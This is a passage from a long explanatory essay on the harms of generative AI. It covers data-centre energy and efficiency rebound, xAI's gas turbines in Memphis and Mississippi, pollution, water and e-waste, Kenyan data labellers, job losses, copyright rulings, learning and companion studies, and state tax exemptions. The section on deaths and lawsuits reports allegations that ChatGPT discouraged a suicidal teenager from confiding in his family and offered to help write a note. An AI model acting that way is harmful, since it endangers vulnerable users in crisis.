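| Reasoning answers | 5 a day for a billion people | 1.0 | 8.6 |
| Coding agents | 10 tasks a day for 20 million people | 1.3 | 11 |
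| Video clips | 100 million a day | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Training | A quarter on top of the above | 0.8 | 6.9 |
| Sum of these uses | | 4.0 | 35 |
| AI-focused data centres | | 17 | 150 |
| All data centres | | 55 | 485 |

The sum is less than a quarter of what the AI-focused data centres used. Agents alone could account for the rest only if another 200 million people had each given them ten tasks a day, which is hard to believe for 2025. Part of the remainder must be companies using AI outside chat apps to sort documents, answer customers and rank billions of search results. Some is research, including experiments that never lead to a product. The figure in the training row may also be too low, because it relies on the estimates Bray found.

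Idle capacity accounts for some of it too. The IEA calculates a server's power as its idle power plus a share of the difference between idle and maximum power, in proportion to how busy the server is. A server that draws 3 kilowatts when idle and 10 at most would draw 8.6 kilowatts at 80% use and 4.4 at 20% use, so each job takes about twice as much electricity at 20% use. Google's busy service had little idle power to spread over its prompts, and a less popular service will have more.

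The remaining 335 TWh, more than two thirds of the total, is for computing in data centres that don't focus on AI, and would be used even if chatbots didn't exist.

So the small figure for a short answer and the large figure for the industry can both be right. The IEA complains that none of the companies publishing energy use per prompt has explained how it will divide its planned capacity between chat, video, agents and training. Until they do, nobody can say with confidence how much of the industry's damage comes from people using AI for everyday convenience, though plain text chat causes very little of it.

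### Why efficiency hasn't reduced the total

The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, faster than for any other energy technology in history. Yet AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. If the tenfold fall applied to everything they did, they would have done the equivalent of 15 times as many of the same tasks. The big providers reported about three times as many active users over the year, so that would be about five times as many tasks per user.

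Part of this is a rebound effect, in which efficiency makes something cheaper and people use more of it. If use grows enough to raise total consumption, economists call it the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that better steam engines had increased Britain's coal consumption. This happens when the elasticity of demand is above 1. At an elasticity of 1, a tenfold fall in cost causes a tenfold rise in use. A fifteenfold rise would mean an elasticity of about 1.2.

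That overstates the rebound, because cheaper computing didn't cause all of the increase. Many people heard about chatbots and tried them, and companies introduced products that do different work. A coding-agent task uses about 440 times as much energy as a short answer, so a person who switches from short answers to coding agents cancels more than two and a half years of tenfold annual efficiency gains.

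Andrew Chien, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, told Science News' *Generative AI is an energy hog* that efficiency gains kept pace with the growth of computing for decades, but that data centres began to outgrow them by the end of 2020. Even if a company truthfully advertises a tenfold fall in energy per prompt, that is no reason to expect its total energy use to fall. The IEA's projection of 950 TWh already assumes large efficiency gains.

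The damage also depends on how the electricity is generated. The IEA expects renewables to supply a bit over a third of all data centres' electricity in 2030, gas about 30% and coal, mostly in China, about 20%. It expects gas generation for data centres to more than double, to around 340 TWh. Tech companies sign contracts for a lot of wind and solar power, but a solar farm in another region can't power a data centre at night, so gas or coal plants often supply that electricity.

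### Gas turbines in Memphis

A data centre usually gets its electricity from the grid, but connecting can take years. Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, avoided the wait in Memphis, Tennessee, by bringing in its own gas turbines. The IEA, without naming the company, describes the project as the largest so far to rely mainly on its own generation. xAI had more than 400 megawatts of turbines there in 2024 and 2025, and removed some once a 150-megawatt grid connection was ready. The county health department approved 15 turbines in July 2025, after many more had already been running without a permit.

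Measurements of the air near the site are limited, and their results are mixed. TIME reported in 2025 that researchers at the University of Tennessee had found peak levels of nitrogen dioxide, a gas that irritates the lungs, 79% higher around the data centre than before xAI arrived. A higher peak doesn't show how much more pollution people breathed on average. Tests the city commissioned that June found no dangerous levels of the pollutants they covered, but they didn't cover ozone, which forms when nitrogen oxides react in sunlight. The tests also sampled the air for only a couple of days, which is too short to rule out harm over a year.

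xAI put turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, to power a second data centre, Colossus 2. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued in April 2026. According to *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026), the complaint alleges that at least 27 turbines with a capacity of 495 megawatts were installed without air permits, and estimates that they could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* gives an alleged 5,000 tons, plus 47 tons of formaldehyde, which causes cancer. Both nitrogen oxide figures are allegations, not measurements, and they are too far apart to describe the same turbines running in the same way.

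xAI has a defence. Mississippi's regulator told it in July 2025 that the turbines needed no permit, because they sat on trailers and would stay for less than a year. On 30 October 2026 Judge Debra Brown accepted that the regulator had told xAI this, but held that its view didn't bind the court and that the plant is not a "mobile source". She refused to dismiss the case. She hasn't yet decided whether xAI broke the law, as Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) points out.

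The federal government has sided with xAI in the NAACP's air permit suit against the company. It asked to join the case as a plaintiff and then dismiss it, according to Law360's *DOJ Wants NAACP's Air Permit Suit Against XAI Tossed*, and the court denied the request on 19 October. The Justice Department then filed a claim against the NAACP, seeking a declaration that the government can end the suit, according to Moltzen's (2026) *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*.

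The state's advice may make xAI less blameworthy, but it doesn't protect the people living next to the turbines from the pollution. That pollution is also the clearest example of an externality in this debate, since a Grok subscriber in another city doesn't pay for the damage to Southaven's air.

Memphis is an extreme case for now. Developers have planned over 100 GW of gas plants dedicated to data centres, but satellite images covering half of that capacity show that three quarters of the capacity examined was still being planned in February 2026. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of these plants to supply data centres by 2030, against a total data-centre capacity of 226 GW. The plants that get built will often be near people. Of 21 very large AI data centres under construction in the United States, 19 are within 65 kilometres of a city of at least 100,000.

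### The price of dirty air

Most of the air pollution from data centres comes from ordinary power stations, often far from the data centres themselves. In *The Unpaid Toll*, Han, Wu and colleagues (2024) estimated the harm this pollution does to public health. They calculated what local power stations emit to supply data centres in each region of the United States, and added emissions from backup diesel generators and chip factories. They then used a model that the Environmental Protection Agency uses to estimate how far the pollutants spread, how many extra deaths, asthma attacks and lost working days they cause, and what these cost in dollars.

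"The Unpaid Toll: Quantifying the Public Health Impact of AI" estimates that the health cost of American data centres could exceed $20 billion a year by 2030. Most of that cost comes from early deaths, so the result depends heavily on the dollar value the model assigns to a life. It is also a high estimate that assumes rapid growth. Households in the worst-affected communities could bear 200 times as much of the cost as those in the least affected.

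The IEA projects that American data centres will use 426 TWh in 2030. Spread over that amount, $20 billion in health costs is nearly 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 7.6 cents for climate damage at the rates used earlier. Someone who asks 30 short questions a day would add about 17 cents a year in health costs, and the heavy agent user about $32. Including air pollution therefore raises the environmental cost by more than half, which is too much to ignore, but the chat user's total is still trivial. These figures are averages for the whole grid. The harm from a turbine beside a neighbourhood would be larger and would need a separate local estimate.

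### Water, mining and discarded servers

Data centres' water use is small worldwide but can be large locally. If every data centre evaporated water at Google's average rate of 1.15 litres per kilowatt-hour of computing, they would use about 0.4 cubic kilometres a year, compared with the roughly 4,000 cubic kilometres of fresh water the world withdraws. But 100 megawatts of computers running all year at Google's rate would evaporate a billion litres, as much as 17,000 residents of Cerrillos, the Chilean town in Hao's example, use in a year. Many of the new sites will be larger than 100 megawatts.

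Companies often build data centres in dry places, where land and solar power are cheap. Bloomberg found in 2025 that about two thirds of new American data centres since 2022 were in areas with high water stress, where people already use a large share of the available water. In February 2026, residents protested over water in Johor, a Malaysian state with one of the world's biggest clusters of data centres, according to Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*.

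A data centre can avoid most of this evaporation by recycling its cooling water in a closed loop, but that usually takes more electricity. Ren told Science News that systems with lower carbon emissions generally use more water, so the best design for the climate may be a poor choice for a town with a shrinking aquifer. A company can make either design look good by reporting only carbon emissions or only water use.

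Servers also become waste, and AI companies replace them quickly because newer chips do much more work per watt. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) estimated in *E-waste challenges of generative artificial intelligence* that generative AI could produce a total of 1.2 to 5 million tonnes of electronic waste from 2020 to 2030. They found that measures such as using servers longer and reusing their parts could cut this amount by 16–86%. The world threw away about 62 million tonnes of electronics in 2022, so even the highest estimate for the whole decade is about 8% of that single year's waste.

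Damage from mining is harder to attribute to AI. Chips, batteries and power equipment need copper, gallium, lithium and other minerals, and mines can pollute rivers and soil far from any data centre. But the same mines supply cars, phones and power grids, and AI's share of their output is mostly unknown. Mining still belongs on the list of harms, although any figure for AI's share of the damage would not mean much.

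### Energy that AI might save

The industry's defenders reply that AI can save more energy than it uses. The IEA estimates that existing applications could save 13.5 exajoules a year by 2035 if every part of industry, transport and buildings adopted them. That is 3,750 TWh, about 3% of the world's final energy consumption and three times what the IEA expects data centres to use that year. An earlier IEA report estimated that AI could cut energy-related emissions by around 5% in 2035, according to Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025). At today's level of emissions, this would be nearly two billion tonnes, more than five times the 350 million expected from data centres.

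Some of these applications already work. In eight European countries, an AI system adjusts heating and air conditioning in 250,000 buildings to ease strain on the grid. A Brazilian tool predicts temperatures in blast furnaces so that operators burn less fuel, and a better forecasting model in Chile lets the grid use more wind power.

However, 13.5 exajoules is the potential saving if companies everywhere copied the successes, and the IEA doesn't forecast that they will. Most of the successes so far are individual projects. Energy companies in the IEA's survey named a lack of digital skills as the biggest obstacle, and only 10% of the world's electricity consumption falls under policies that open up the data AI tools need. Savings can also shrink, because a factory with lower energy costs may produce more. The IEA also estimates that economic growth caused by AI could raise world energy demand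 by 1–4% in 2035, which might cancel out the whole saving. Oil and gas companies also use AI to find and extract fuel.

Even if the savings are achieved, it's doubtful that they will come from chatbots. According to the IEA, many energy tools still use older kinds of machine learning, and specialised models typically have a footprint many orders of magnitude smaller than the large generative models driving the growth in electricity use. The blast furnace tool could exist without ChatGPT, and asking a chatbot for a birthday poem doesn't make that tool work any better. Counting the tool's savings as a benefit of the chatbot confuses two products that are both called AI.

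Generative AI overlaps to some extent with the AI that could produce these savings. Researchers who predict the properties of new battery materials use the transformer, the design behind most chatbots, and engineers increasingly use language models to search technical records. Revenue from chatbots may also pay for research that helps elsewhere. A defender of generative AI could fairly credit it with any savings that would not have happened without it. To offset the 465 TWh that AI-focused data centres may use in 2030, those savings would have to equal about an eighth of the full potential of 13.5 exajoules. If the world achieved only a quarter of that potential, generative AI would have to be responsible for half of the savings, and nothing the IEA has published comes close to supporting that.

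## Harm to workers, creators and users

A data centre uses more electricity as people use it more, but not all the social harms that critics list grow with use. Anthropic downloaded millions of pirated books years ago, and prompts sent today don't add to that collection. But an employer who gives a trainee's work to a chatbot may do new harm every year. Someone deciding whether to use these products therefore needs to know both how bad a harm is and whether one more use makes it worse.

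### Data labellers in Kenya

Companies that train models pay people to label pictures, rate answers and mark material the model shouldn't produce. Much of this work goes to outsourcing firms in poorer countries, and Kenya has become a centre for it. Workers have to sort thousands of crime-scene images before a model can learn to write autopsy reports, as Rojas (2025) reported for AFP in *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain*. Ephantus Kanyugi, a Kenyan labeller, described zooming in on dead people's wounds to outline them. He said the workers got no mental health support.

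The case with the clearest link to ChatGPT involves Sama, an American outsourcing company with over 3,000 workers in Kenya. TIME reported in 2023 that Sama's staff had read descriptions of child sexual abuse and torture so that OpenAI could build a filter for such text. CBS News reviewed documents in which OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour per worker, while the workers got about $2. Sama says this is a fair wage for the region. It's hard to believe that managers and offices needed the other five sixths of the fee. OpenAI and Meta, another Sama client, replied that they are committed to fair wages and access to counselling, according to Outsource Accelerator.

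In *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026), Michael Geoffrey Asia says he annotated pornography for eight hours a day, then worked a second job posing as AI sex chatbots. He developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress, and now helps run the Data Labelers Association, which campaigns for better pay and care.

These accounts show that the harm happens, but not how common it is. WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) describes a survey of only 57 Kenyan data workers, all of whom volunteered to respond, during a wave of redundancies. The men had earned an average of about $200 in the previous month and the women rather less. Most earned at least the minimum wage for similar jobs, but only two in ten men, and no women, earned enough to cover their living and working costs. Six in ten respondents found the work mentally exhausting. People with complaints may have been more likely to answer,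 so the survey could overstate these problems among data workers in general.

Fairwork (2025), a research project that scores employers, interviewed 32 Sama workers and gave the company 3 out of 10, down from 5 in 2023. Sama pays above the legal minimum and on time. In August 2025 it raised its lowest Kenyan salary to about $238 a month, still below independent estimates of what a worker with dependants needs. It has also begun to pay for compulsory meetings and rework, but offers no permanent contracts, even to long-serving workers. In AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators* (2026), former moderators for an unnamed American outsourcing firm in Nairobi describe long unpaid spells "on the bench", waiting for a call about the next project.

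Most of the lawsuits are about Facebook. A group of 185 former moderators sued Meta and Sama, and some say they watched horrific content eight hours a day for $414 a month (ABC News, *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court*). Meta argued that Kenyan courts couldn't hear the case, but lost that argument on appeal in September 2024 (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre). In April 2026 the labour court ruled in favour of 187 moderators (Ground News, 2026). Another 30 want 3.6 billion shillings, about $28 million (Muthoni, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*). In November a Kenyan campaign group called for compensation and tighter rules for outsourcing firms (Ngugi, 2026, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*).

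These lawsuits are good evidence of how such work can harm people. But it would be wrong to attribute the moderators' injuries to generative AI, because social networks needed moderators before ChatGPT existed and Sama gave up content moderation in March 2023.

The amount of labelling depends on how many models companies build and how much they spend on improving them. One more prompt doesn't require a worker to look at another image of a corpse, although revenue from a growing market funds more models and therefore more labelling. A boycott could also hurt the people it is meant to help. When Meta ended its contract with Sama and left Kenya, more than 1,000 workers lost their jobs. Edwin Mwaura, who has labelled data for eight years, wants the companies to find out about working conditions, and credits them with providing work.

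Better pay would cost very little. Doubling the pay of Sama's 3,000 Kenyan workers would cost about $8.6 million a year if they all earned the lowest salary, which is less than a cent for each of a billion chatbot users. The low pay is therefore harder to excuse, but it also isn't necessary for the convenience that chatbots offer.

### Jobs that disappear or never open

The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the 2005–19 trend had continued. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) takes this figure from a November report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say that employers are mostly holding back on hiring rather than firing people. They accept that higher interest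 rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain some of the gap.

A trend line is a weak counterfactual because a small change in its slope greatly changes the estimated shortfall, which here is about 4.5% of the 33.4 million jobs projected. If white-collar employment growth had slowed by two thirds of a percentage point a year after 2019 for reasons unrelated to AI, that would account for the entire shortfall.

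Payroll records give better evidence. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks between 3.5 and 5 million employees at a fixed set of American firms through June 2026. It ranks occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could affect. Since November 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by about 11% in the most exposed two fifths of occupations and grown by about 10% in the rest. The exposed group was therefore about 19% smaller than if it had kept pace (89 workers instead of 110 for every initial 100). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms rose by 6%.

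The decline is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where people mainly use it to help with their own work. One would expect this pattern if AI were the cause, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that it is. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap than their payroll sample does.

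Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, offer a different explanation. They used unemployment insurance records to estimate the risk of unemployment in each group of occupations. In occupations exposed to AI, the risk started rising in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, and then levelled off. It followed interest rates closely, and after the researchers accounted for those, exposure to AI after ChatGPT's release explained almost nothing more. They also found that graduates whose courses had covered more of what language models can do got jobs faster after ChatGPT's release, which is evidence against the view that those skills have lost their value.

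Interest rates probably explain much of what happened in 2022 and 2023. They don't explain well why the gap kept widening until mid-2026, long after rates peaked, or why it affects young workers but not their older colleagues. The unemployment records also end in October 2025 and leave out many graduates who never found a first job. Frank and colleagues tried to cover those graduates with LinkedIn profiles, but their data on job starts ends in December 2024, before coding agents could do a junior programmer's work for hours at a time.

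Studies of graduates also disagree. In *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, Orr, Tucker and Warren rated each university subject's exposure to AI by the jobs its earlier graduates had taken. Among new graduates in the most exposed subjects, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* argues that exposure to AI doesn't appear to be driving the weak job market, and notes that fewer graduates now work in jobs that don't require a degree than in 2017.

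AI has probably reduced the hiring of young people in jobs exposed to it, but it is unlikely to account for all of the 1.5 million missing jobs. How much a particular use of AI harms workers depends on what it replaces. A marketing firm that stops hiring junior copywriters because a chatbot writes the first drafts adds to the harm, while a student who uses one to shorten a cover letter takes no one's work. The firm's customers may pay less as a result, though, and those productivity gains belong among the benefits.

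### Copied books and the charge of theft

Bray and Schuurkes both describe the training data as stolen. They argue that companies copied people's books, pictures and articles without asking or paying, built valuable products from them, and now sell those products in competition with the people who made the originals. In their view, taking what belongs to someone without consent is theft, and a person who uses the product benefits from stolen goods.

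Defenders reply that nobody lost anything, since an author whose novel is in the training data still has the novel and can still sell it. They add that writers have always learned from published books without owing royalties to everyone they read, and that a model mostly keeps statistical patterns, not the text. In the United States, the legal version of this argument is fair use, a rule that allows some copying without permission. Courts consider, among other things, whether the copier makes something new and whether the copying harms the market for the original.

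Andrea Bartz, the novelist with 21 reasons for refusing generative AI, and two other writers sued Anthropic for copyright infringement in 2024. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training on books was fair use, calling it "exceedingly transformative". He also allowed Anthropic to scan printed books it had bought. But he ruled that fair use didn't cover downloading more than seven million pirated copies and keeping them in a permanent library.

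Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of some 482,000 books, before legal fees and the publishers' share. The number of books covered is only about 7% of the number of pirated copies. Many copies were duplicates, and the settlement covers only books whose owners had registered the copyright in time, so authors whose pirated books weren't registered got nothing.

The charge of theft is fair for the pirated library, at least in the ordinary sense of taking something that one should have paid for. Under Alsup's ruling, it isn't the right legal description of training on books the company had bought. A writer can still reasonably object to a company's use of her work even if the law permits it, and money paid after a lawsuit isn't the same as consent. But a right to stop others from learning from a published book would be strange and very broad, and few novelists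 would want other authors to be able to use it against them.

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided a similar case in Meta's favour, but only because the writers suing the company had argued it badly. He thought training would often be illegal, because a model can flood the market with competing books. Alsup had compared that complaint to objecting that schoolchildren learn to write well. Chhabria rejected the comparison, since a child who reads a novel can't then produce thousands of rivals to it. Chhabria's argument is stronger, because most writers worry mainly about the amount of competition.

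In November 2025 the High Court in London ruled that an image model from Stability AI wasn't an illegal copy of Getty Images' photographs, because it didn't store them. A week later a Munich court ruled against OpenAI because its models had memorised song lyrics and could repeat them. The rulings concern different laws and evidence, but together they show that a model can learn patterns from most of its data and still memorise some of it.

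In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) showed 960 Americans short scenarios in which a chatbot went wrong. Most participants knew that chatbots can give false answers, but they were often unaware of problems with how developers collect and use data.

The evidence that creators have lost income comes mainly from freelancers. *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) found that writers' monthly earnings on Upwork fell by about 5% relative to less affected freelancers after ChatGPT's release, and those of designers and artists by about 9% after the release of image generators. *Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2025) found that advertisements for image-creation work on another platform fell by 17% relative to those for manual work. In a 2024 survey by Britain's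 Society of Authors, 26% of illustrators and 36% of translators said they had lost work to generative AI. The survey relies on members' own explanations, but the two platform studies, which have comparison groups, also found declines.

This lost income is a separate harm from the copying. An illustrator would lose the same commission to an image generator trained only on licensed photographs. The royalty scheme that Bray hopes for would compensate people whose work went into the model, but not a translator who lost her clients without ever having published anything. Companies copy the work when they train a model, so another prompt doesn't repeat the copying. Competition grows with use, but only when a generated picture or text replaces one that somebody would have paid for. Someone who generates a picture of his dog for fun, for example, probably wasn't going to commission a portrait.

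### Reliance and thinking skills

Some harms fall on users. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, some with a version that gave hints instead of answers, and some with only their books and notes. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, but when its users then sat an exam without it, they scored 17% lower than students who had practised without AI. Students who had used the hint-giving version did about as well on the exam as those who had practised without AI.

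In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 people, mostly junior software engineers, to learn an unfamiliar programming library, and gave half of them an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group didn't finish significantly faster. People who asked the assistant to explain things scored higher than those who just had it write the code.

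In both trials, people learned less from practice when a chatbot did it for them, which is unsurprising. The trials measured learning soon after a short task, so they can't show that years of chatbot use make people worse at thinking.

The best-known study in this area, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), provides weaker evidence. It recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools. The ChatGPT group showed the least connectivity between brain regions, and 83% of them couldn't quote correctly from the essay they had just written, compared with 11% in each of the other groups. But only 18 people came back for the final session, in which the groups swapped methods. Lower brain activity is also to be expected during an easier task and isn't a sign of damage. The researchers asked journalists not to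 write about "brain rot".

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who use AI at work. Those who trusted the tool more said they thought less critically about its answers. But people are poor judges of their own thinking, and they may reasonably trust the tool more with easy tasks that need little thought.

This kind of harm grows with use, but it also depends on the purpose. Someone who already writes well loses little by having a chatbot write a dull email, but someone learning French who has it do their exercises misses the practice they need. Adults can weigh this harm for themselves, because it falls on them, but a 14-year-old with homework due in the morning is less able to do so.

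### Companions and loneliness

AI companions are chatbots that play the part of a friend or partner. A survey cited in *Generative Confidants* (Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine, 2026) estimated that 72% of American teenagers had used one at least once, and that 52% did so at least a few times a month.

Lonely teenagers have more reason to look for an AI companion, so a survey could find that users are lonelier than other teenagers even if the companions had no effect. In a group of 100 teenagers, for example, 20 might be lonely. If half of them and a quarter of the other 80 tried an AI companion, 10 of the 30 users (33%) would be lonely, compared with 10 of the 70 non-users (14%). A third factor, such as moving to a new town or becoming depressed, could also lead to both loneliness and heavy use.

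Experiments can separate these explanations if researchers decide at random who uses the chatbot. Fang and colleagues (2025) came close in a four-week trial with nearly a thousand people, which OpenAI helped to run. They randomly assigned participants to different voices and topics, but gave everyone a chatbot, so there was no comparison group without one. Volpato and colleagues note that people who chose to chat for longer than the experiment required reported less socialising and more emotional dependence, but these people may have been more isolated or dependent to begin with. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, by De Freitas and colleagues, reports experiments in which talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person did. These experiments measured feelings only over minutes or days, so using a companion could still do harm over two years.

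Volpato and colleagues also followed 24 adults who regularly turned to chatbots for emotional support. All of them mentioned convenience, and many valued having something to talk to when no person was available. By some estimates, at least 70% of people with mental illness worldwide get no treatment. A fair comparison for many users is therefore between a chatbot and having nobody to talk to, rather than between a chatbot and a therapist.

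### Deaths and lawsuits

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant over several months, discouraged him from telling his family how he felt and offered to help him write a note. OpenAI denies causing his death. It says that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had suicidal thoughts before he started using it, and that he got around its safety measures. Seven more lawsuits against OpenAI followed in November 2025, several of them over deaths. Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, agreed in January 2026 to settle a lawsuit by the mother of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer.

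Counting suicides among chatbot users couldn't show how many the chatbots caused. Around 700,000 people die by suicide each year, and about a tenth of the world's population used ChatGPT every week in late 2025. If users had the same suicide risk as everyone else and ChatGPT had no effect on it, roughly 70,000 users would die by suicide each year. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people, showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in their conversations. Chatbots may have prevented some of these people's deaths by persuading them to call someone.

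The transcripts are much better evidence than the count. If a chatbot tells a boy in crisis to hide his feelings from his mother, that is a serious failure even if nobody can prove that he would have lived otherwise. *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (2026), by Voinea, Register and colleagues, holds a company morally responsible for harm it could broadly foresee, even though it can't control every answer, because it can monitor conversations, add safeguards and change the model after release. The paper takes seriously the objection that the lawsuits are a moral panic, like older fears about novels and video games. People linked suicides to a novel by Goethe in the eighteenth century, but he couldn't watch each reader or rewrite the book as they read it. The companies' ability to foresee and reduce harm is a good reason to blame them and to demand safeguards. OpenAI introduced parental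 controls in September 2025, and Character.AI later stopped open-ended chats for under-18s.

It's a much weaker reason for an adult to stop asking for recipes or packing lists, since those requests don't make anyone else's conversations more dangerous. Users may still be complicit in what the company did if they pay it or benefit from pirated books, but that claim needs a separate argument.

### Which harms grow with use

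The table starts with the harms that have the strongest evidence.

| Harm | Evidence | How much is due to generative AI | Does one more use add to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pirating books for training | Strong: a court ruling and a $1.5 billion settlement | All of it | No, the copying is in the past |
| Low pay and distressing work for data labellers | Strong that it happens, weak on how often | Some: many lawsuits concern Facebook | Hardly: it follows the building of new models |
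| Learning less from practice | Good for short tasks, little on lasting effects | All of it in the trials | Yes, for the user, if AI does the practice |
| Lost income for freelance writers and artists | Fairly good on two platforms | Probably most of the measured fall | Yes, if it replaces paid work |
| Fewer jobs for young workers | Moderate and disputed | Probably some, size unknown | Yes, if it replaces a hire |
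| Deaths after chatbot conversations | Detailed in a few cases, with no reliable total | Disputed in each case | Not for ordinary tasks, possibly for a user in crisis |
| Loneliness from AI companions | Weak: mostly correlations | Unknown | Possibly, for heavy users |

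## Harm to the state: public money, household bills and democratic institutions

Researchers can use audits and power bills to test much of the claim that data centres cost their host regions money. Evidence that AI harms government and democracy is weaker, partly because researchers can't observe how the same election would have gone without chatbots.

### What the tax exemptions cost

Thirty-six American states offer data centres tax incentives (Hong, 2026, *Big tech is investing millions in data centers*). The usual incentive is an exemption from sales tax on servers and other equipment. This exemption is worth a lot because the equipment costs more than the buildings and companies replace it every few years.

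Virginia hosts more data centres than anywhere else in the world, and two official bodies there seem to disagree about whether its sales tax exemption for them pays for itself. Staff of the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission, which audits programmes for the legislature, estimated in November 2026 that the exemption had saved data centres an average of $811.5 million a year in state tax. The business it attracted brought in $179.4 million, or 22 cents per dollar, according to Potomac Local News' *Virginia data center tax break returns 22 cents per $1* (2026). But the Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026) estimates a return of $1.70 per dollar.

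About two thirds of the revenue in the Department's estimate goes to cities and counties, mostly as property tax, and JLARC's figure of 22 cents excludes that local revenue. Loudoun County expects nearly $1.3 billion from taxing data centres' equipment this financial year, 40% of its general fund, according to The Commonwealth Institute's *Virginia’s Data Center Tax Debate* (2026). The institute, which is critical of the exemption, objects that Loudoun's revenue does nothing for the rest of the state.

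Neither ratio shows whether Virginia gained overall, because both include all the tax that companies avoided as a cost. Virginia lost sales tax only on data centres that would have come anyway. A company that would otherwise have built in Ohio would have paid Virginia nothing.

The Department estimates that data centres using the exemption in the 2024 and 2025 financial years will bring in $5.3 billion in other taxes by 2029, and that the exemption saved them $3.2 billion. If all of them had come without it, Virginia and its counties would have collected both amounts, about $8.6 billion. On these figures, the exemption raises revenue overall as long as fewer than 62% of the data centres would have come anyway. The Department puts that share at 10%, following a 2019 JLARC estimate, which would mean a large net gain. If the share were 70%, the exemption would have lost Virginia about $700 million.

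In 2022, with almost no data, Georgia's auditors borrowed Virginia's assumption that 90% of data centres came because of the exemption. Justice and Shepherd (2025), in *Tax Incentive Evaluation*, lowered Georgia's estimate to 30%, using a statistical model built from records of data centres in all 50 states. An older study cited in the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Data Surge* (2026) estimated that 75–98% of companies that receive incentives of any kind would have made the same choice without them. Georgia's 30% is more believable than Virginia's 90% because it rests on much more recent data, though the share might be different in northern Virginia.

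The Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (2025), a summary of the same research, puts the state revenue forgone in the 2025 financial year at $474 million. If the state would have collected 70% of that without the exemption, it lost $332 million and got back $41.5 million in other taxes. That is a net cost of about $290 million for about 10,100 jobs, or $29,000 each. More than four fifths of the jobs were in construction. Justice and Shepherd calculate that each dollar forgone adds $2.86 to Georgia's economy, compared with $1.32 if the state had collected the dollar and spent it on public services. This is the best argument for the exemption, but the $2.86 includes company profits, which may go to shareholders outside Georgia.

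In Texas the exemption cost $5.4 million in 2015. The state now expects to lose $3.2 billion over two years, and its chief revenue estimator says the next estimate will be "significantly higher", The Texas Tribune (2026) reported. Auditors had checked only 20 of the 138 qualifying data centres, and six of those 20 had broken the terms, at least four by creating too few jobs. A company that invests $200 million has to create only 20 well-paid jobs. If all the investment went on exempt purchases, the state would give up $12.5 million, or $625,000 per required job.

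Defenders of the tax exemptions say they shouldn't be called a cost. The Reason Foundation's *Texas’ data center tax exemptions are good tax policy* (2026) argues that a sales tax should fall once, on the final customer, and that Texas already exempts factories' machinery for this reason. If every firm in a supply chain pays the tax, the customer pays it several times over. The principle is sound, but it depends on the state taxing the final sale, and much of what a Texas data centre produces goes to customers in other states and countries.

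A tax exemption also differs from pollution because it transfers money from taxpayers to companies, and perhaps their customers, rather than destroying it. Adding the full $474 million to AI's climate damage would therefore exaggerate the total harm. The complaint is about fairness, and legislators can act on it. Texas passed its exemption in 2013, nine years before ChatGPT, and Republicans there are now considering repeal. Virginia kept its exemption in 2026 but introduced a temporary electricity tax that could raise $1.2 billion from data centres.

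### Who pays for the grid

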